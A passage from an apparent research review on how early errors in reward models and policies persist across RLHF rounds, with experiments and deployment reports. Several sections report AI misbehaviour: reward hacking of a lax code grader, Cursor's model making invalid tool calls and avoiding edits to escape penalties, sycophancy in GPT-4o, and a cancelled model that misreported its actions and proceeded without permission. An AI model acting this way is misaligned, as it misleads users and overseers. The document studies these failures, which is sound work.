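Early data can also become wrong because people change their minds. Suppose people prefer A to B by 1 for the first 500 comparisons and then prefer B to A by 1. A learner that keeps all the data needs about 500 new comparisons before its estimated gap falls to zero. After 5,000, its estimate is still about −0.8 instead of −1.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) studies a system that chooses among answers from several language models for each user. The system learns first from comparisons, then from users' ratings of the answers it picks. It never learns how a user would have rated the other answers, so if a user's tastes change, it may keep picking the wrong kind of answer. The usual exploration bonus does not solve this, because it shrinks as a kind of answer becomes familiar and does not grow back when predictions start to fail.

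PEARL restores some of the lost uncertainty. If a prediction is worse than the user's recent average, the program updates the matrix that stores its uncertainty:

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

Here g is the chosen answer's feature vector (not the correction in the previous method), r is the user's rating, r̂ is the predicted rating and η sets the strength of the effect. Suppose g has length 1, and the uncertainty has fallen to about 0.100 after 100 similar answers. With η = 0.01, a prediction error of 0.6 raises the uncertainty to about 0.116. Uncertainty about unrelated kinds of answer stays the same. The program also explores more for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

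The first test of PEARL used ten simulated users with known preferences. After 500 training interactions, every user's preferences were reversed. PEARL reached an average reward of 0.848, compared with 0.795 for a standard exploration method and 0.711 for a greedy learner that kept updating but never explored deliberately.

A larger test used real ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored answers from 21 language models. After the initial training, the researchers inverted all the ratings of some users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows average ratings at the end of the test over 20 runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the best answer would score 0.875.

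| Share of users inverted | PEARL | Greedy learner that keeps updating | Model that stops updating | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When the preferences of half the users were inverted, most of the recovery came from continuing to update the model, which added 0.060 to the average rating. Ordinary exploration added 0.009, adjusting exploration to each user's prediction errors added 0.006, and restoring uncertainty added 0.025. When no preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy learner 0.684, so the extra exploration lowered the score only slightly.

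Forgetting everything at the same rate worked badly, and the best method that used only a sliding window of recent data scored 0.560 with half the users inverted, barely better than chance. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that such methods discard knowledge that is still valid, because a user who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones. Their main test doesn't cover that case directly, since it completely reverses an affected user's ratings. PEARL also trains on at most the 2,000 most recent ratings after deployment, so old comparisons don't keep pulling its estimates back as they would for a learner that refits to all its data.

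## Language-model experiments with repeated feedback and different starting models

Unlike the small networks of the previous section, reward models for text start as language models already trained on a large amount of text, and developers often refit them over several rounds of feedback. An early error can therefore persist in the old comparisons, in the weights of the reward model or the policy, or in the language model that both started from. Most of the relevant experiments measure the policy, and only a few measure the reward model.

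### Gold models in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues labeled comparisons with a gold reward model because collecting enough human labels for their measurements would have cost too much. The gold model came from Ouyang and colleagues' project and had 6 billion parameters, while the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the team always labeled the one with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no errors. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% of them for testing.

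Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going through the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score after training, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

Simple random error in the reward model can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 above average on the learned reward are then, on average, 1 above average on the gold reward, and answers that score 4 above are 2 above. The gold score rises half as much as the learned score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they observed requires a different kind of error, or noise that isn't normally distributed. One candidate is error on answers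 that the comparisons covered poorly. The main argument for collecting feedback in rounds is that new comparisons of those answers could correct this error.

### Four rounds of new comparisons

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested that argument in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and reward models with 70 million. In each of four rounds, the newest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy on it for 6,000 steps. Every new reward model started from the same language model, so an error from an earlier round could reach it only through the comparisons. The researchers ran nearly all the set-ups with eight random seeds, and one with four.

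They varied three choices that a developer has to make in every round.

| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | All rounds pooled; latest round only; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round | Pooling was best, and the sample did slightly better than the latest round |
| Reward used to train the policy | Latest reward model; mean or minimum of all the models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
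| Policy at the start of the round | The original supervised model; last round's policy; a mixture | The original model was the most reliable |

When the researchers pooled comparisons and restarted the policy each time, the gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 units of KL divergence from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, however the researchers combined the comparisons. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

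By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the latest-only model had 1,000, so pooling could have helped through either the quantity or the variety of its data. The fixed-size sample, which mixed comparisons from every round without increasing their number, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more data.

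The gold model labelled every comparison correctly, so the early error in these experiments was a gap in coverage. If the first 1,000 labels had been wrong, pooling would have kept them and relied on later data to dilute them, while using only the latest round would have discarded them. Pooling may not keep its advantage in that case.

Combining reward models was less useful. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* had examined groups of reward models in a similar gold-model set-up with a single round. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the scores of models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as pooling the comparisons.

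Average scores can also hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. The researchers therefore compared the whole distribution of learned scores with that of gold scores. The two distributions moved closer at first, then apart again as the policy began producing answers outside the range that the gold model, standing in for people, had compared. They moved apart in all four rounds, fastest in the first.

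### When the reward recovers and the policy does not

Continuing from the previous round's policy gave much worse results than restarting from the supervised model. The continued policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The restarted policies, with comparisons combined in the same way, improved in every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. A policy trained for a long time on a faulty reward gives almost the same kind of answer every time, so it rarely samples a better one that training could reinforce. If the probability of a good answer has fallen from 10% to 0.01%, the initial push from policy-gradient training is 1,000 times weaker, even under a perfect reward model. In the continued runs, the KL penalty does not pull the policy back either, because each round measures divergence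 from the policy at the start of that round.

A compromise is to start each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. On average, policies trained this way improved steadily over the rounds, and more so with the larger reward models. But the runs that had overoptimised most strongly did not recover.

Refitting the reward model is therefore not enough to repair a policy that has already trained on the faulty one. The comparison does not show how much of the failure lies in the policy's weights, because a continued policy also generates the answers for the next round of feedback. Its reward model may therefore learn little about better kinds of answer. Training a fresh policy on the reward learned in a continued run would help show whether the policy's weights or the reward model caused the failure.

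Even with restarts, the rounds are not guaranteed to settle on one reward. Wolf and colleagues apply a theorem about predictive models that change the data they later learn from. A reward model is stable if training a policy on it and refitting it to the results would leave it unchanged. Under the theorem, repeated refitting converges to a stable reward model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the reward changes the new data only slightly. The second condition generally fails for RLHF, because a tiny change in reward can change which answer is best.

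A stable reward model can still be wrong. If it gives a mistaken score to an answer that the policy no longer produces, refitting will keep returning that score, so stability does not rule out lock-in.

### The same comparisons on different base models

Restarting a policy removes what it learned from earlier rewards but keeps what its base model learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Reward models also have base models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models with different base models learn the same values from identical comparisons in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

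The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score possible one-word answers. They then compared the scores of two groups of words from a psychological dictionary: agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. Among ten publicly available reward models, those built on Llama (from Meta) ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma (from Google), which favored communion words. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma reward models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama reward models.

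The public models also differed in size and training data. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and settings. The table shows less encouraging results for two other pairs of base models and training methods.

| Base models | Comparisons | Difference in values after training |
|---|---|---|
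| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remained, but more data reduced it |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000, from a different dataset | Narrowed early in training, then remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps. It then stayed about the same for the remaining 5,600 steps, although training was still on its first pass through the data when the narrowing stopped. Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and the Llama reward model did not shrink during that run and may have grown.

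For Llama and Gemma, the starting values seemed to have a temporary effect that about 100,000 comparisons could mostly overcome. That figure is not a general requirement, because it comes from a handful of training runs and only two groups of words, and it did not hold for Qwen.

Another team trained the reward models that used more than 630,000 comparisons. Its method keeps the part of the network that predicts words and penalises changes that would damage the model's ability to write. Christian and colleagues suggest that this could preserve the base model's values, but nobody has trained a matching pair on the same data without the penalty. They trained their own reward models with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a relatively small set of added weights instead of the whole network. This may also have helped the original values persist.

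Two reward models that rank the same words differently cannot both be right, but these experiments have no gold model for values, so they cannot show which is closer to what people want. The disagreement may persist because the networks change little in response to the evidence, or because the comparisons contain little evidence about agency and communion. If the comparisons are the problem, collecting more of the same kind would be inefficient, and a smaller number that directly contrast agency with communion might work better.

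The base model's values can affect the final system in two ways, through the reward model and through the KL penalty, which keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy. For example, a starting policy might output "freedom" 60% of the time and "love" 40%, and the reward model might give "freedom" a reward 0.5 higher because of values inherited from the base model. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.25, training multiplies the odds of "freedom" by e², or about 7.4, so the policy outputs it 92% of the time. If the reward model were neutral, the figure would stay at 60%.

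A larger base model does not appear to solve the problem. Christian and colleagues also compared the probabilities that language models assign to each word, using 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, the Llama model gave "freedom" a higher probability relative to "love" than the Gemma model did, and the difference generally grew with model size. This comparison covered only the language models that reward models start from, not trained reward models.

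### Values that the policy already holds

Chatbots usually go through supervised training on sample answers after pretraining and before learning from comparisons. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured policies, not reward models, to find out when a policy's values change. They asked the policies 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used another language model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

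Supervised training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model much more neutral on immigration. The average probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, made it more supportive of immigration. The stances in the two datasets differed in a similar way, although neither dataset was designed to teach a political position.

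Training on two standard preference datasets then changed these values much less, under three different algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which slightly understates it, since the probability of a supportive stance on climate change rose by 0.20 under one algorithm and 0.27 under another. For most topics and algorithms, though, the values from supervised training largely persisted.

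To find out why, the researchers examined the preference data and found that the winning and losing answers usually differed in style or length but rarely in stance. They then generated new pairs of answers for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it, and trained the policies to prefer one side.

With these clearer data, the result depended on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation strongly reinforced a stance that the policy already favoured, but shifted the policy only partway towards a stance it did not favour. SimPO, a related method without a reference policy, produced smaller changes. Proximal policy optimisation, which trains on a separate reward model under a KL penalty, hardly changed the policy's stance on immigration in either direction. Weakening the penalty allowed a larger change.

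Much of the original persistence therefore came from a lack of relevant evidence in the standard datasets. Under a strong KL penalty, the old values persisted even when the evidence was clear. The measurements do not show whether the reward model had learned the preferred stance in those runs. It could have learned it while the penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how easily further training reverses a correction. It uses the term "elasticity" for a language model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. The experiments use supervised training, without reward models or comparisons.

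In one test, the researchers saved each model at three points during supervised training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Across three models and three datasets, training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 cases, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers conclude that returning towards pretrained behaviour is easier than moving away from it. Part of the difference could instead come from how predictable the target answers are, which also affects training loss.

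In a second test, which provides stronger evidence, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more desirable examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. A higher starting score alone would not explain why they ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

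Ji and colleagues offer a mathematical account in which a language model compresses all its training data at once. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$|D_i|\,\Delta \mathrm{KL}_i \approx \text{constant}$$

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the divergence between the model's output and that dataset. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution and treats training as ideal compression, so the exact proportion may not hold in practice. The result concerns how long a successful correction lasts. An early error could disappear after good feedback and return after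 a little unrelated or harmful training.

### Networks that learn less after a bad start

A neural network may also fail to correct an error even when later data contain everything it needs to do so. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define primacy bias as overfitting to early experience in a way that damages later learning. Their agents received the true reward directly, so the experiments test only policies and the networks that estimate future rewards, not learned reward models.

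In the most extreme case, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and the program updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. Normal training then resumed, but the robot still had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

The researchers next tested whether such agents fail because they collect poor data. They took an agent that performed badly because it made nine updates per step, and gave all its stored experience to a new agent with fresh weights. The new agent soon approached the best possible performance, so the stored data were good enough, but the old network had been unable to learn from them.

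Their remedy keeps the data and periodically resets some or all of the network's weights. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656. The benefit exceeded 100% with 32 updates per step, a setting that increases the risk of overfitting. Deleting the stored data at each reset was harmful. Wolf and colleagues' best set-up similarly pooled old comparisons while restarting both the reward model and the policy.

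The same kind of damage can occur when a language model learns from preferences. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with direct preference optimisation. In one run, they made 200 updates on a single small batch before training normally on the remaining data. That policy never matched the mathematics performance of one trained normally throughout. The damage did not require wrong labels, though few developers would repeat one batch so often. The researchers' remedy moves the weights partway back towards the initial model, but it also changes the data and the loss function, so its success does not show how much the resets alone help.

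*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training (2026)* considers a related problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers. Its hypothesis is that pretrained models represent common kinds of example much better than rare ones, and that later training changes those representations too little for the policy to explore the rare cases. A simplified version of the experiment uses image classifiers pretrained on far more examples of some classes than of others. This work also concerns the trained policy rather than a learned reward.

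A bad start may have less lasting effect on larger networks. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers on either random or correct labels for 30,000 updates, then gave them all the same 120,000 further updates, three quarters of which used correct labels. Small networks that started with random labels ended up less accurate than those that started with correct ones. In sufficiently wide networks, the gap almost disappeared.

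The small networks had mostly forgotten the random labels by the end, so remembering them did not cause the damage. Harwani and Zheng suggest that a small network has to reuse units that the early data had already shaped, while a wide network can use other units. Measurements of which units were most active broadly fit this explanation.

The gap persisted, however, in language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, Harwani and Zheng trained some models on English and others on another kind of text, such as computer code or German. All the models then trained on a mixture that was three quarters English. Those that had started with the other text predicted English less well at the end. The researchers increased the amount of training data with model size, so even the largest model had little spare capacity. The gap seems to depend on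 a network's size relative to what it has to learn.

Mixing some of the later data into early training reduced the gap. The researchers replaced 30% of the updates with updates on samples of the English text that would otherwise come mainly in the second half. An equivalent for reward models would be to include comparisons of unusual or high-quality answers starting in the first round, instead of waiting for the policy to produce them. The experiments did not involve reward models or policies trained on preferences, so this application is untested.

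### Does the order of wrong labels matter?

A direct test would train three copies of a reward model on the same set of comparisons, some of them wrongly labeled. The first copy would get the wrong labels at the start of training, the second at the end, and the third at random points throughout. Everything else, including the number of updates, would stay the same. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on reward models.

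The random-label experiment by Harwani and Zheng comes closest to testing the effect of order alone, but it also changes what data the networks see. The classifiers that started with correct labels received 120,000 updates on correct labels in total, and the others received 90,000. The researchers trained the classifiers until their performance levelled off, so a shortage of correct labels is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The mix of data also differed in the language-model experiment, where English made up 87.5% of all training in one case and 37.5% in the other.

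Studies of wrong labels in reward-model training have varied how many labels are wrong. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF (2024)* reports that, for several datasets and model sizes, swapping the preferred and rejected responses had no effect on accuracy until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences (2026)* replaced labels with random ones when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model. The model's score on a standard test fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the labels were random, and to 0.532, close to chance, when all were.

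This tolerance is unsurprising if the errors are random. Suppose answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, and A wins 73% of correctly recorded comparisons. If 30% of labels are swapped at random, A still wins 59%, which gives an estimated gap of 0.37. With 40% swapped, A wins 55% and the estimate falls to 0.19. The reward model still ranks A above B in both cases, but with much less confidence. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer would do more damage, and these experiments do not measure how long such errors last.

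For a very simple learner, wrong labels at the start should matter less than wrong labels at the end. An example is a program that estimates only the gap between A and B, going through the comparisons once and adjusting its estimate by 0.01 times the prediction error each time. Near the correct gap of 1, any remaining error shrinks by about 63% for every 510 correct comparisons. After 5,000 comparisons, almost none of the error from early wrong labels would remain, but the same labels at the end would still affect the estimate.

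A neural network could behave differently because early labels also shape the features it uses to process later ones. The training schedule also matters. If the program reduces the size of its updates over time, late labels have less influence. If it goes through a shuffled dataset several times, the data within a round has hardly any early-to-late order.

Order is therefore most likely to matter between rounds, when a developer continues training an old reward model on new comparisons. Tien and colleagues did this in their unsuccessful 50-round test. Fitting a new reward model to all the test's comparisons would have shown whether the old weights caused the failure.

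## Reports from deployed systems

Developers of chatbots and coding assistants also train their models in many rounds, and a few have published accounts of rewards that went wrong. These accounts involve real users and far larger models than those in the experiments, but they provide less evidence about causes. Nobody measures the intended reward, so the developer decides that a behaviour is an error after seeing it. Developers also rarely train a control copy of the model without the suspect reward.

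The company also chooses which cases and numbers to publish. According to *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI adopted a framework in September 2026 for reporting misbehaviour sooner, even when the company has not explained or fixed it. The framework is OpenAI's own, so outsiders cannot tell which cases are missing.

A report from a deployed system can show that an error existed, roughly when people noticed it, and whether it continued after the developer removed a suspected cause. OpenAI has published two detailed reports of this kind, but neither describes a reward fitted only to pairwise comparisons. They therefore provide more evidence about whether errors persist than about whether a reward fitted to comparisons converges.

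### A habit that outlived its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, from GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI checked these two words during an investigation into complaints about an overfamiliar tone, because a safety researcher had come across them a few times. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation.

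ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the reward was or how often the words appeared. A rise of 175% could be from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses, or from 4 to 11 per thousand.

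The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6%, a rate of 0.03% without it would have risen to about 0.09%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. That is the most likely explanation, but other causes can't be ruled out without a training run that leaves out the reward.

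The habit could then pass to later models because OpenAI used some model outputs for supervised training. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised training data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The table traces the error from the reward to GPT-5.5.

| Where the error was | What OpenAI found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the Nerdy personality | Higher scores for creature words in most datasets | Removed the reward |
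| ChatGPT under the Nerdy prompt | Two thirds of "goblin" mentions | Retired the personality in March 2026 |
| The same models without the prompt | A proportional rise during training | No separate remedy reported |
| Data for later supervised training | Many examples with creature words | Filtered them out |
| GPT-5.5 | More mentions than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality | Added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool |

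GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit, so the fixes to the reward and data came too late to prevent it. OpenAI does not say how much of the habit came from the supervised examples and how much from the faulty reward, which may still have been in use for part of the training.

A developer has to fix both the faulty reward and the outputs used to train the next model. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, the reward triples that rate in each generation of models, and each new model starts by imitating the previous one's outputs. After two generations the rate is nine in 1,000. If the developer then removes the reward but keeps the outputs, the next model still starts at about nine in 1,000, and nothing pushes the rate down. Restarting the policy worked better than continuing it in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, but it would not help here if the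 new policy learned from the same outputs.

Filtering works only for errors that someone has identified. OpenAI's search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, whereas most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A keyword search cannot find a habit such as agreeing too readily.

The instruction in Codex was a workaround that suppresses the goblin habit without changing the model's weights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction and restore the habit.

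Without intervention, this process would have reinforced the error, because the reward favoured creature words and the reused outputs contained them. To correct it, people had to notice the pattern and trace its source. OpenAI retired the personality about four months after the first clear sign, and GPT-5.5 still had the habit afterwards. OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained entirely after the fixes, so its account shows a long delay but does not establish lock-in.

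### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

The creature words prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to run the controlled experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained 120 versions of two small language models, each on one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. The training used sample answers instead of a reward. To measure how confined a behaviour was to its training prompt, they subtracted its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under that one.

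Behaviours spread further beyond the training prompt when that prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default, which is its state without an added system prompt. Distance from the default, measured before training, correlated with how confined a behaviour stayed, at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Goblin mentions taught under a "Playful Mentor" prompt stayed mostly confined to it, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between that prompt and the others. The wider spread at OpenAI therefore needs further explanation.

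Training history is one possible explanation. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then taught it sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) under other prompts. The gap for sycophancy was 7.4 points with the first stage and 20.7 points without it, so earlier training on one habit had made a different habit spread more widely. Commercial models go through many stages of training, which might have the same effect, but nobody has tested this on OpenAI's models.

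Another experiment used a faulty reward, so it is closer to OpenAI's case. The model had to solve programming problems, but the grader accepted any answer that supplied its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. After training, the model exploited this flaw in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited doing so.

Zhao and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour under the default prompt s₀:

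$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}}(s_{\text{train}}) + w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_0)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid s_0)\big)$$

Here L_task is the ordinary training loss under the training prompt, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Exploitation fell to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the exploitation, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

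Developers can use the method without knowing where the reward is wrong. But like other KL penalties, it helps preserve any fault the starting model already has.

### A quick rollback and a slower correction

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI reversed the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

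Adding a signal can reverse a ranking even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, while user ratings are 2 points higher for the flattering answer. The frank answer leads by 0.4 when the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 when the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

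Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who had the old one. The results were good, and so were the automated evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The A/B test was poor protection against this error because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users liked the answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

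By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback removed only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the restored version, from late March, was also one of the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding, and did not release a less validating default model until GPT-5 in August. OpenAI had described the restored version as more balanced without mentioning that it was still sycophantic, though less so.

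OpenAI could correct the April error in GPT-4o quickly because the error was conspicuous and the company could undo it by restoring a recent version. The older sycophancy was slower to correct because going back further would have meant losing improvements OpenAI wanted to keep. The creature words posed a similar problem because they had built up over several models. Restoring an old model would also have left the faulty reward and the contaminated data in place for the next training run.

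After the rollback, OpenAI committed to letting behaviour problems such as deception block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Pearl reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026). The model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The published account does not trace these faults to a reward, so the case is evidence of earlier detection but provides little evidence of how the errors arose.

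### Other errors carried forward or caught early

Reused text can carry an error forward even when no reward is involved. The system card that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models in May 2025 describes such a case. About 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment had entered Claude Opus 4's pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the experiment's fictional setting. An early version of the model sometimes responded as if a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods, had told it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. Anthropic trained the model to answer the experiment's prompts as an older, unaffected Claude model would, which removed most but not all of the behaviour.

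Anthropic reported in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that an early version of the model occasionally gave similar responses. That version mentioned the false instructions but did not follow them. The behaviour was much rarer in the final version, although Anthropic had applied no specific remedy. Other training evidently suppressed most of it, but Anthropic does not establish which part. Anthropic also began adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude the transcripts from future training data.

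In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) observed for Apollo Research that the model sometimes reasons about how training will shape its successors, so a model's reasoning might affect what later models learn.

If the developer notices an error, frequent retraining can shorten how long it persists. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on rewards derived from users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These figures measure the benefit of the whole method, not how well it corrects reward errors.

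Jackson and colleagues found two such errors. One was that Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Because discarded examples brought no penalty, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, which is worse than getting no score. Collecting more data would not have helped, because Cursor was discarding exactly the examples that revealed the problem. Cursor fixed the error by counting invalid calls as failures.

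In the second error, the model avoided risky code edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to exploit a faulty reward, because users trying to get work done will notice. This is plausible for errors that get in the user's way, such as broken tool calls, but less so for flattery, since GPT-4o's test users preferred the version that flattered them.
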